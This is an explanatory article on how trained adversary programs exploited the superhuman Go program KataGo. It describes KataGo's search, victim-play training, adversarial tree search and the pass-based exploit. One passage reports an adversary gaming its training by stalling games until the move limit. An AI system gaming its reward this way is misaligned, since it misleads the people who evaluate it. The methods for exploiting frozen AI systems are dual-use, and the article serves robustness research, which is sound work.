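# How adversarial search found exploitable errors in superhuman Go programs

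## The rules of Go that matter here and how KataGo chooses its moves

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the victim. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that the adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs beat the adversary. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. A strong human player later learned the method from records of the adversary's games and used it to win without a computer's help. The case bears on whether a weaker party can find the errors of a stronger system.

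### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black starts. A stone stays where its owner put it unless the opponent captures it. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* gives the complete rules in ten short statements, and computer Go generally uses this version.

Stones of one colour form a connected group when they touch horizontally or vertically; diagonal contact does not count. An empty point next to any stone in the group is a liberty of the whole group, so a lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties and a lone stone in the corner has two. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the player removes all of its stones from the board. The same rule applies to a group that forms a ring. Its liberties are the empty points next to it, both inside and outside the ring, and the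 whole ring is captured when they are all filled.

A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent's next move can capture it. The owner can often escape by adding a stone. The beginner's guide from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, shows a threatened stone "running" this way. It also shows that placing a stone diagonally does not help, because it gives the threatened stone no new liberty.

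Some groups are permanently safe, usually because they have two eyes, which are separate empty spaces enclosed by the group. An opponent can capture a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing into the eye, which takes its last liberty. A group with two eyes can't be captured this way because the opponent would have to fill both, and the first of those stones would capture nothing and have no liberty of its own, as the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains. Most rules forbid such a self-capture. Tromp and Taylor's rules don't, but they bar any move that repeats an earlier board position, as a single stone that is immediately removed would. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can get them, and dead if the opponent can capture it whatever the owner does. Strong players can judge this many moves before anyone fills the last liberty. KataGo's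 published rules also define a stricter condition that a program can check mechanically. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves.

If White captures a single black stone and Black could immediately capture the stone that took it, the players could repeat these captures forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so Black must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat that White has to answer. A broader rule, superko, bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

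A player may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and each side then scores one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point that only its stones enclose. White receives a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues used 6.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. A weaker player may instead start with handicap stones, which are extra black stones placed on the board before White's first move. Nine stones, the customary maximum, is a huge head start.

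People and programs end the game differently. Suppose Black has walled off 21 points, and one hopeless white stone sits among them. Two people would agree that the white stone is dead, remove it, and give Black 21 points. Under Tromp and Taylor's rules, if both sides pass with the stone still there, White scores one point for it and the other 20 points count for nobody, because they touch both colours. Black has to capture the stone first, and loses no points by doing so, since every stone Black plays inside its own area still counts as a point. Tromp and Taylor allow removal by agreement as an optional shortcut, but KataGo scores automatically. This difference led to a dispute over the first attack on KataGo, which induced it to pass too early. For their matches, Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the rules that first removes enemy stones from areas an algorithm can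 prove safe. KataGo trained on many rule sets, with the current one given as an input, and this version made up the largest share.

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which is based on AlphaZero but takes less computation to train. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. KataGo uses a neural network, a large adjustable function that takes a board position as input. The input marks where the stones are, the last five moves, and which stones belong to groups with one, two or three liberties. It also marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long forced chase in which every attacking move puts the fleeing group back in atari.

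Two of the network's outputs matter in play. The policy head gives every legal move, including the pass, a probability of being the right one. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the position. Other heads predict things like the final owner of each point on the board. They speed up learning because their errors show where on the board the network was wrong, which a win or loss alone does not.

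KataGo could simply play the policy head's favourite move, and researchers call this playing without search, or with one visit. Normally it looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way the search takes the move *c* with the highest total of

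score(*c*) = V(*c*) + 1.1 × P(*c*) × √(total playouts so far from this position) ÷ (1 + N(*c*))

Here V(*c*) is the average value of all positions already examined after that move, P(*c*) is the probability from the policy head, and N(*c*) is the number of playouts that have already gone through the move. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it once, and updates the averages along the path. After a set number of playouts, KataGo generally plays the move that received the most playouts. The number of positions it examines before choosing a move is called the number of visits.

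Suppose that after 100 playouts, move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 playouts and an average value of 0.50, while move B has a probability of 0.3, 20 playouts and an average of 0.46. The formula gives A a score of 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 and B a score of 0.46 + 0.16 = 0.62, so the next playout goes to B despite its lower average. Move C has a policy probability of 0.001 and no playouts. In place of its missing average, KataGo uses the average value of the present position minus a deduction, which comes to about 0.30 here, and the formula's second term adds only 0.01. Even after 10,000 playouts, C's score would be only 0.41. A very long search can therefore leave a good move unexamined if the policy head gives it a very low probability. If the value head misjudges a position, the error enters every average above that position in the search tree.

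KataGo's search also has to predict the opponent's replies. It does this with KataGo's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used the victim's network instead.

Training starts from random play. KataGo plays games against itself, searching before each move, with random noise added to the policy so that it sometimes tries unusual moves. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the distribution of playouts from the search, and the value head towards the actual result of the game. Because a search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, the policy head improves by imitating it, and the next search starts from a better guess. In Wu's main run, a new network replaced the old one only after winning at least 100 of 200 test games against it. That run lasted 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million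 games. Later training, much of it on volunteers' computers, went far beyond this. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the network they attacked (b40c256-s11840935168, the 2022 network for short) took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100.

### How strong KataGo is

The evidence that KataGo is superhuman depends on results from another program, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, which Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe in *ELF OpenGo*. They matched an early version, the prototype, against four professionals then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each professional played five games with no time limit and was offered extra pay for winning. The program took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts, and won all 20 games.

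Wang and colleagues linked this result to the 2022 network through matches between programs. They used Elo ratings, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about 91 per cent of games and a 70-point gap about 60 per cent.

| Player | Basis for the estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in 2022 | Public ranking of professionals | 3845 |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | 20 wins in 20 games, taken to imply at least 90 per cent against the best human | 4245 or more |
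| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 visits | About 150 points above the prototype | 4395 or more |
| Best KataGo network of 2019, 80,000 visits | Slightly ahead of ELF OpenGo at equal search (239 wins in 400 games) | 4395 or more |
| Same KataGo network, 1,600 visits | 834 points lower, by extrapolation | about 3561 |
| 2022 network, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the player in the row above | about 2738 |
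| 2022 network, 8 visits | 325 points above no search | about 3063 |
| 2022 network, 512 visits | 1,762 points above no search | about 4500 |

On this scale the 2022 network without search plays like a weak professional, and Wang and colleagues call it superhuman beyond 128 visits. In a 2024 follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits. The difference matters little for the main attacks, which succeeded even when KataGo used thousands of visits.

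Some links in the chain are uncertain. Winning twenty games out of twenty is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true winning rate as low as 83 per cent, which would lower every rating below the first row by about 120 points. Facebook AI (2019) announced that the final ELF OpenGo beat the prototype 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to about 70 points rather than 150. With both corrections, the 2022 network at 512 visits is still roughly 450 points above the best human. A check that did not rely on the chain gave a similar answer for play without search. A slightly older KataGo network, playing without search on the online server KGS, ranked among players of about top-100 European standard, though people play less carefully online and can try a fixed program repeatedly until they find what works.

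The whole table depends on the assumption, which Wang and colleagues state, that strength is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, by a margin that the ratings predict. A single number per player cannot represent rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one rival and loses to another. The ratings are therefore good evidence of how KataGo fares against opponents who play ordinary Go, but not of how it fares against an opponent built only to beat KataGo. ELF OpenGo's games against professionals hinted at this problem. Tian and colleagues noticed sudden drops in the program's estimate of its winning chances, which they attributed to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

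### The case for expecting robustness from self-play

Before the attacks, it was reasonable to think that a program like KataGo would have no large weakness that was easy to find. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a way of playing, called a Nash equilibrium, against which no opponent can win more than the fair value of the game. A player's exploitability is how much more than that the best possible opponent could win, so it is zero at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on an equilibrium, such as fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly adopts the best reply to the average of the other's past play. A simpler, practical argument is that a program training against itself faces an opponent looking for its mistakes in every game, so it should already have met the exploits that are easy to find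 and learned to stop them.

Tseng and colleagues list further reasons why Go looked like a favourable case. Average play is far above human level, the opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the game is inherently adversarial, so training for robustness need not conflict with training for strength.

The proofs do not cover KataGo as built, because its replies are approximations by a finite network and it mostly plays against its current self. Under those conditions, self-play can cycle. A learner that only has to beat its latest version can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning each time without improving overall. Tian and colleagues noted that a self-play rating rises whenever a network beats its immediate predecessor, regardless of how it would do against older versions. When they computed ratings from a full tournament among the saved versions of ELF OpenGo,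 they found a stretch of training in which the program had become weaker, a decline that did not appear in its self-play rating.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that high-level Go has very little non-transitivity, meaning loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They pictured a game as a spinning top whose height stands for skill and whose width stands for the amount of non-transitivity. The top is narrow at the bottom, among players trying to lose, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

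Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the wide part exists. If each player can send *n* bits through its moves before the result is settled, two strategies can identify each other and then play out a result assigned in advance to that pair. Any pattern of wins and losses among about 2ⁿ strategies is then possible, including a single loop. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies play poorly because they lose some games by prearrangement. The narrow upper part is a hypothesis, which they supported with measurements on nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games from an online platform, with non-transitivity strongest at middling ratings.

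Czarnecki and colleagues model a game as a stack of layers in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so loops occur only within a layer. They show that self-play against a group of past opponents keeps making progress as long as the group is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. If the hypothesis holds, the layers near the top are small, so a few opponents should be enough. Wang and colleagues reasonably inferred that matches involving a player as good as KataGo should be mostly transitive.

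Czarnecki and colleagues also noted that a learning algorithm asked to beat a particular opponent may find a strategy that is weak against everyone else, and that people had found exploits of this sort in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Such a strategy does not fit easily into the upper part of the spinning top. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In a strictly layered game, those three must share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same broad band as the amateurs despite its high rating.

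## How the adversary was trained

Wang and colleagues found such an opponent by training a new network against KataGo alone, with winning as its only goal. They did this twice, using the same method. The first run produced an adversary that won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, trained again, and got the adversary that captures rings of stones. Later runs produced more adversaries of that kind, so this one is called the original cyclic adversary.

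### What the attacker can do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. Wang and colleagues let the adversary influence its victim only by playing legal moves. They also gave the attacker gray-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position and read the output. It cannot see the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it cannot compute gradients, which would show how small changes to the input shift the output. Tseng and colleagues kept this threat model in their follow-up.

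The researchers trained the adversary without using KataGo's weights, although anyone can download them. The method should therefore also work against a program whose owner keeps the weights private but lets others query the policy head. A Go server that returns only the chosen move would give an attacker less access than that.

The victim's weights stay frozen throughout the attack. This gives the attacker a large advantage, because the adversary can practise for as long as it likes against a target that learns nothing from the games, whereas a person who lost ten games to one trick would start to watch for it. Most people also run KataGo with frozen weights, since they download one network and use it unchanged. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim during the attack as one possible defence.

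### Exploitability, and why an adversary gives only a lower bound

Exploitability, the margin by which the best possible opponent can exceed the fair value of the game, has a simple formula. Let W(μ, π) be the share of games that an opponent μ wins against a player π when each takes Black half of the time. Since there are no ties, one colour would always win under perfect play. Two perfect players who alternate colours would therefore win half of the games each, and ½ is the fair value. The exploitability of π is

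exploitability(π) = max over all μ of W(μ, π) − ½

The highest possible value is ½, for a player that at least one opponent always beats. For a program like KataGo, π stands for the network together with its number of visits, because the same network plays differently when it searches more.

Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, because it is taken over every possible way of playing. A trained adversary is one particular μ, so its win rate cannot exceed the maximum. A win rate of 97 per cent, averaged over both colours, therefore means the exploitability is at least 0.47.

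A low win rate proves much less than a high one, because the victim may be sound or the training may have failed to find its weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a series of nine adversaries against successively hardened victims. Three of the adversaries did badly, which made their victims look robust. But the ninth adversary, which they trained for longer, beat every victim in the series, including those three. The researchers' best guess is that the three weak adversaries had got stuck during training.

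### Learning from games against a frozen opponent

The adversary's network had 6 blocks (groups of layers) and 96 channels (separate grids of values computed by each layer). It had about 1 million adjustable weights, compared with about 47 million in the 2022 network, and each evaluation took about 1/48 as much arithmetic. Its weights were random at the start, so it began training with no knowledge of Go.

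Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with victim-play, a variant of KataGo's self-play. In self-play, one network plays both sides and trains on the moves of both. In victim-play, the adversary plays against the frozen victim and trains only on its own moves, because training on the victim's moves would teach the adversary's policy head to copy the victim.

The rest of the training follows KataGo's, except that the result of a game now depends on a particular opponent. The value head therefore learns how often this adversary beats this victim from a given position. If the victim regularly fails to capture a group of the adversary's stones that is dead by any normal standard, the adversary learns that the group is worth having, whereas a network trained by KataGo's self-play would learn that it is lost.

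Wang and colleagues switched off several features that make KataGo a versatile teaching tool for human players, such as handicap games and random komi. They also dropped the test that a new KataGo network had to pass before replacing the old one, since training was stable without it. The adversary played on boards from 7 by 7 up to 19 by 19, with 35 per cent of its games on the full board.

This training rewards any way of winning, including ways the researchers did not intend. In one later run by Tseng and colleagues, the adversary learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached a limit of 900 moves. The training program then scored the board as it stood, so an adversary could in principle stall while that score favoured it, even if it would lose once the game was played out. At one point 59 per cent of games ended at the limit. The researchers began to count such games as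 losses, which cut the share to 22 per cent. They then penalised these games more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the share fell to zero.

The victim also has to play the same way in training as in evaluation. KataGo uses different settings for generating training games than for playing matches, and Tseng and colleagues found that some adversaries did better in training than in evaluation. In one run the gap was about 14 per cent. They narrowed it by matching the victim's training settings to those used in evaluation.

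### Searching with the victim's own network

The adversary also looks ahead before it moves. Its search has to predict the moves KataGo will actually play, including its mistakes. Ordinary tree search would do this poorly because it is designed for an opponent that finds the best reply.

Adversarial tree search, or A-MCTS, gets this from the victim's network. Its playouts follow a different rule for each side:

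- On the victim's turn, the search runs the victim's network on the position and draws a reply at random, using the policy head's probabilities. A reply with a probability of 0.9 comes up about nine times in ten.
- On the adversary's turn, the search takes the move with the highest score under KataGo's formula, using the adversary's own policy head.

The averages and counts in that formula also change. Each position *x* in the tree gets a weight *w*(*x*):

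*w*(*x*) = 1 if it is the adversary's turn at *x*, or if the game is over there

*w*(*x*) = 0 if it is the victim's turn and the game is not over

The count N(*c*) for a move *c* is the sum of these weights over all positions reached through *c*, and V(*c*) is the weighted average of their values. The weights differ because victim-play trains the adversary's network only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, so its estimates for other positions are not reliable. A finished game needs no estimate because its result is known. After the last playout, the adversary samples its move, with higher probability for moves with higher counts.

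An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the adversary can play a safe move that wins 30 per cent of the time, so its value is 0.30. It can also set a trap. If the victim misses the trap, the adversary's chance of winning is 0.95. If the victim sees it, the chance is 0.05. The victim's policy head gives a probability of 0.9 to moves that miss the trap. A-MCTS then values the trap at

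0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

and plays it. Ordinary search assumes the best reply, so as the playouts add up the value of the trap falls towards 0.05, and the search chooses the safe move. Ordinary search is right if the opponent is strong everywhere. Against an opponent with a known blind spot it throws away most of the adversary's chances.

The adversary can choose the better move even if its forecast is inexact. In this example the trap is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × *m*, where *m* is the probability that the victim misses it, so it beats the safe move whenever *m* is above about 0.28. But the adversary can choose wrongly when the victim searches and the forecast doesn't account for it. If searching lowers *m* to 0.2, the trap is worth only 0.23, but A-MCTS still values it at 0.86 and plays it. The original cyclic adversary made errors like this. A Go expert on Wang's team studied ten games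 that it had lost, and in four of them it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn. In some of these cases it waited because its search had predicted that the victim would not defend.

Wang and colleagues described four versions of A-MCTS, which differ in how they predict the victim's reply.

| Version | Prediction of the victim's reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | A draw from the victim's policy head | One run of the victim's network per position |
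| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, after averaging the policy head over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, as KataGo does when it plays without search | Up to eight times the cost of simulating the victim in A-MCTS-S |
| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | A new tree search with the victim's network at every one of the victim's turns | Grows with the number of visits simulated |
| A-MCTS-VM (victim model) | A draw from a copy of the victim's network, after further training to predict the victim's moves against this adversary | Same as A-MCTS-S during play, plus the training of the copy |

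Both adversaries trained with A-MCTS-S, and the original cyclic adversary used 600 visits a move. A-MCTS-S takes the least compute of the A-MCTS versions. About half of its visits call the victim's large network, and the other half call the adversary's small one. It models a victim that plays without search almost perfectly, but underestimates one that searches. A-MCTS-S++ removes the small remaining error in modeling a victim without search, but it performed no better in tests.

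A-MCTS-R simulates the victim's search. If the simulation uses the victim's settings and number of visits, its prediction differs from the victim's real reply only by chance. This is rarely practical. An adversary using 600 visits of its own to simulate a victim with 1 million visits would need hundreds of millions of visits for every move. Simulating the victim with 100 visits adds only about 60,000, and Wang and colleagues found that even a short simulation helped somewhat.

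Wang and colleagues proposed A-MCTS-VM for later work. It starts from a copy of the victim's network, so it needs the victim's weights, which gray-box access does not provide. An attacker without the weights could train a predictor from scratch, using only the victim's moves. Wang and colleagues expected this to take a very large number of games, since imitating continuous-control programs had already taken tens of millions of steps.

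### A curriculum of stronger victims

A network with random weights would lose nearly every game against a strong opponent and learn little from the losses. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. The opponents were checkpoints, versions of KataGo's network that the project saved throughout training and published. Once the adversary's win rate against one checkpoint passed a threshold, training moved to the next.

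The first adversary, which exploited passing, was trained in only six steps. It started against checkpoint 127, the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks, then played four later checkpoints and finally the 2022 network. None of these victims searched, and the threshold was 50 per cent throughout. Starting late in KataGo's training saved computing and did little harm, because checkpoint 127 without search lost every game even against a program that played random legal moves.

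With the rule against early passing in place, these quick wins disappeared, and the second run needed 28 steps.

| Steps | Victim | Victim's visits per move | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Early KataGo networks, the same size as the adversary's | 1 | 50% |
| 4–6 | Networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 7–10 | Four successive networks with 40 blocks | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | The 2022 network | 1 | 50% |
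| 12–28 | The 2022 network | From 2 to 131,072, mostly by doubling | 75% |

The adversary's attack changed as training moved to stronger victims. An early attack that worked against the first victim worked poorly against checkpoint 127 and the 2022 network. The later attack that beat the 2022 network also beat checkpoint 127 but did much worse against the first victim. Wang and colleagues concluded that different checkpoints have different weaknesses.

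Tseng and colleagues, who trained further adversaries with the same method, usually kept the 75 per cent threshold but raised it to 90 per cent once the victim used many visits, typically 512 or more. Games against a victim that searches deeply take much more computation to generate, so it helps to learn as much as possible from games against shallower searches first. In one run, increasing the victim's visits from 4 to 8 caused a large drop in the adversary's win rate and almost stopped progress, so the researchers added steps at 5, 6 and 7 visits. Later in the same run, the curriculum moved from 128 to 256 visits too soon. The adversary's win rate collapsed, and it recovered after they went back to 128.

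### What the training cost

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days and about 92,000 games. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days and about 1 million games, while KataGo had needed about 57 million games to produce the 2022 network. The cyclic adversary used less than 2 per cent of KataGo's games but a much larger share of its computing, mostly because of the victim's search. It first beat the 2022 network, playing without search, after only 164 GPU-days, by which time it had done 227 million of its 545 million training steps. Nearly all of the remaining computing went into games against a victim that searched. Averaged over the whole run, a game took about 190 seconds of V100 time. The researchers who trained the adversary estimated that a game in KataGo's own training took about 24 seconds.

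The last part of the training raised the adversary's win rate only slightly against moderate search. After 1,206 GPU-days, the adversary already won 94 per cent of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits with the rule against early passing, and by the end it won 96 per cent.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the cyclic adversary took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues estimated 10 per cent. Both papers give 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary, but they use different estimates for KataGo. Nobody measured KataGo's training compute directly, because volunteers' computers did much of the work.

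KataGo's developer did document an earlier stage of the training, which took 6,730 GPU-days and produced about 1.23 billion training positions. The 2022 network had trained on about 2.90 billion. Wang and colleagues assumed that each later position took at least as much computation as the average earlier one, and scaled up to get a lower bound of 15,881 GPU-days for KataGo's training. If the assumption holds, training the adversary took at most 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The assumption could fail if the volunteers' computers reused many more stored results than the earlier machines did, since KataGo does not run its network again on a position whose evaluation it has stored.

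Tseng and colleagues made a closer estimate. The documented stage began with small networks, which lowered the average compute per position, so they used only its last 118.5 days, when KataGo generated its games with large networks. Over that period a million positions took about 7.2 GPU-days. KataGo searched more before each move in the volunteer stage, and they counted each position from that stage as taking 1.25 times as much compute. The other 1.67 billion positions then come to about 14,950 GPU-days, which brings KataGo's total to 21,681 and the adversary's share to 10 per cent.

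As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker could always repeat the victim's whole training, using 100 per cent of its compute, and expect to win half of the games. An attacker who has the victim's weights could also win half, without any training, by playing a copy of the victim. An attack therefore reveals a weakness when it wins far more than half of the games with far less compute than the victim's training used, and the cyclic adversary does so on either estimate.

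The attack still took a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues used about 930 GPU-days on several kinds of graphics processor, most of them faster than a V100. A single V100 would need 2,223 days, or about six years, to do the same work. The adversary was a much weaker Go player than KataGo, but it trained on a million games.

### Telling an exploit from better play

Training against KataGo for long enough could in principle produce a stronger Go player, and its wins would then be little evidence of a hidden weakness in KataGo. A stronger player should also beat the players KataGo beats. If the adversary loses to them, the results are non-transitive, and its wins over KataGo must come from something specific to KataGo.

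Wang and colleagues also tested the adversaries against people. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both adversaries with either colour. The novice won overwhelmingly against the first adversary, and beat the original cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. The researchers also let anyone play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Kyu are the grades below expert level, and they count down towards 1 as a player improves.

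One flaw in the test is that the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and a novice does not play like KataGo. A version with a good model of human replies might have done better, but Wang and colleagues doubted that it would have won many more games, because their adversaries did not do well even against other KataGo checkpoints.

The researchers trained one adversary against the 2022 network and another against checkpoint 127, and each did better against its own target. General strength cannot explain why the adversary trained against the 2022 network did worse against checkpoint 127, the weaker of the two opponents. Ordinary Go programs keep getting stronger as they search more, but the original cyclic adversary did not. Against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and more search did not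 help and may have hurt.

### Earlier attacks on game-playing programs

In 2020, before the attack on KataGo, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries of this kind against programs that controlled simulated humanoid bodies competing with each other. Other researchers had trained these programs by self-play. According to Tseng and colleagues, the programs performed below human level, which left open whether they were vulnerable only because they were not very capable. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo to answer that question.

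*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) came closer to targeting superhuman play. Poker researchers had already measured how much a program could lose to its worst opponent, but their exact calculations do not scale to larger games, and their approximations depend on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues developed a general method that uses search and deep learning to train a best response to a given program. They tested it on several games, including Go, where one target was a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits a move.

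That copy's strength is hard to determine because it never played KataGo or a human, and its owner has not released it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against other programs, on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. Its results against Pachi, an open-source Go program, gave 3,813 or 3,419, depending on how much Pachi searched. Its results against the older program GNU Go gave 3,174, about the level of the world's top 300 players. A fourth estimate, which used AlphaGo's match with the champion Lee Sedol, put the copy slightly above him. The 2022 network's strength is clear. Tseng and colleagues rated it at about 5,120 with 4,096 visits, a setting at which the cyclic adversary won nearly every game.

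Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for individual positions that superhuman Go programs of the AlphaZero type misplay, instead of training an opponent to beat them. They added moves that make no difference to a position and looked for cases in which the program then made a mistake that even a beginner could see. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed that the program's move was obviously inferior in 90 per cent of them. However, the attacker could place the extra moves for both sides, which a real opponent cannot do. Wang's adversary had to reach its winning positions in a full game, with KataGo choosing every second move.

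## The first exploit, based on passing, and what its repair revealed

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (November 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that their first adversary, which exploited passing, won more than 99 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Go players objected that it had only exploited a technicality of scoring. The objection was partly right, but trying to block the exploit led the researchers to a much more serious one.

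### How the adversary won

FAR AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary walls off one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo. The adversary also scatters weak stones across KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo appears to have a huge lead, so it passes before capturing them. The adversary passes too, which ends the game.

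Suppose, for example, that Black, the adversary, holds a corner worth 70 points and has 15 stones scattered elsewhere. White, the victim, has 58 stones on the board, and the remaining 218 points are empty. Two human players would agree that the 15 stones are dead and remove them, and White would win by 227.5 points, including komi. Under computer scoring, the 218 empty points count for neither player because they touch stones of both colours. Black gets 70 + 15 = 85 points, White gets 58 + 6.5 komi = 64.5, and Black wins by 20.5.

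The modified rules used in these games remove dead stones automatically, but only from areas that an algorithm can prove safe. White's area fails that test because Black could capture White's walls by continuing to play while White passed every turn. Black's corner needs no such proof because it contains no white stones.

The best version of this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. Wang and colleagues examined a further 250 games. The victim passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After the victim's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average, the network predicted that it would win by 134.5 points, although one more pass would make it lose by about 86.

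The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of the same games with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with more than 220 for the victim's network. The adversary had the advantage of training on thousands of games that ended this way, but its accuracy shows that a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudged them because they look very different from the positions in its self-play games.

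### A little search stops it

When KataGo plays without search, it can pass because the policy head gives passing a high probability. With search, it can also examine what happens after the pass. If the search includes a pass by the opponent, the game ends there, so KataGo scores the board under the rules instead of using the value head's estimate, and finds that it has lost. The exploit can still work if the search is too short to include that reply, which the policy head gives a low probability.

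The 2022 network usually needed only a few visits of search to defend itself. The adversary won only 15.3 per cent of its games against the network at 8 visits when using A-MCTS-S, which assumes a victim that does not search. More search by the adversary did not help. With A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, it won 87.8 per cent at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16. It could not beat the network at 32 visits or more.

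The first reports claimed that the attack worked against stronger search. The version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* for a workshop on machine-learning safety gave a win rate above 50 per cent against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search, and the version for a workshop on reinforcement learning gave more than 80 per cent at 64 visits. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, tested the published positions and could not get KataGo to pass in them with even a tiny amount of search. According to a commenter in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Wu thought a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches against itself was a plausible explanation. The 2023 paper's limit of 32 visits is consistent with Wu's test, and the early figures for stronger search should be disregarded.

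### Was it only a technicality?

On the Online Go Server (OGS), players in the 2022 forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* were mostly unimpressed. One called the exploit "winning on some technicality" and thought KataGo could easily be changed to capture every dead stone before passing, though this would make it less fun to play against. Another pointed out that every rule set on the server lets players remove dead stones by agreement. The user who started the thread wanted to see a "true" adversarial attack on KataGo but was not sure one was possible.

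Critics argued that KataGo had trained under different rules from the ones used to score these games. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, replied on Reddit that KataGo had trained on these rules and that the adversary used a copy of KataGo's own code with the scoring unchanged. The researchers had also turned off an option that makes KataGo pass more readily as a courtesy to human opponents.

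In that thread, Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, at first suspected that the attack exploited the documentation of the rules rather than the program, because a person seemed able to copy it easily. After Gleave explained how strict the test for safe territory is, Pelrine agreed that the attack involved more than the rules. He later joined the project as its Go expert.

A Go player on LessWrong who had first blamed the scoring system also withdrew the objection after another commenter pointed out that KataGo stops passing when it searches more. If passing had been correct under the rules KataGo was using, more search would not have changed the move. This change is the best evidence that the network made a real error.

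Mind Matters (2022) identifies the team member who replied on LessWrong as Tony Wang. He added that the victim would have lost the sample games under every area-scoring rule set KataGo has ever supported. Area scoring counts stones as well as enclosed points. He concluded that the team had found a genuine exploit of the policy network, "triggering a failure that it was trained to avoid".

A commenter there accepted most of this but doubted that the error mattered, because the network suggests moves for the search to check, and checking fixes this error completely. The commenter added that training the network to avoid the error might use up capacity it needs for ordinary positions, or make it too cautious about passing, which would annoy human opponents. Another commenter, ChristianKl, thought KataGo deserved praise for passing when a person would want it to.

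These objections limit what the exploit shows. The 2022 network badly misjudged a kind of position under rules it had trained on, and a weak program found the error by playing against it. But the exploit gave no advantage against KataGo at the settings most people use, or in games where players agree on which stones are dead. It also did not show that KataGo misjudged which stones could be captured, since the scattered stones were dead.

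Wu gave the research qualified support in the Reddit thread. He objected to calling KataGo near-superhuman at 64 visits, because that is true only in the kinds of positions it has trained on. But he said Go players already knew of positions in which superhuman programs play far below human level. His main example was the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern. Several AlphaZero-type programs misjudged many of its variations, and people who had studied those variations could exploit the errors. KataGo avoided the problem only because its developers had added training on variations that people had selected.

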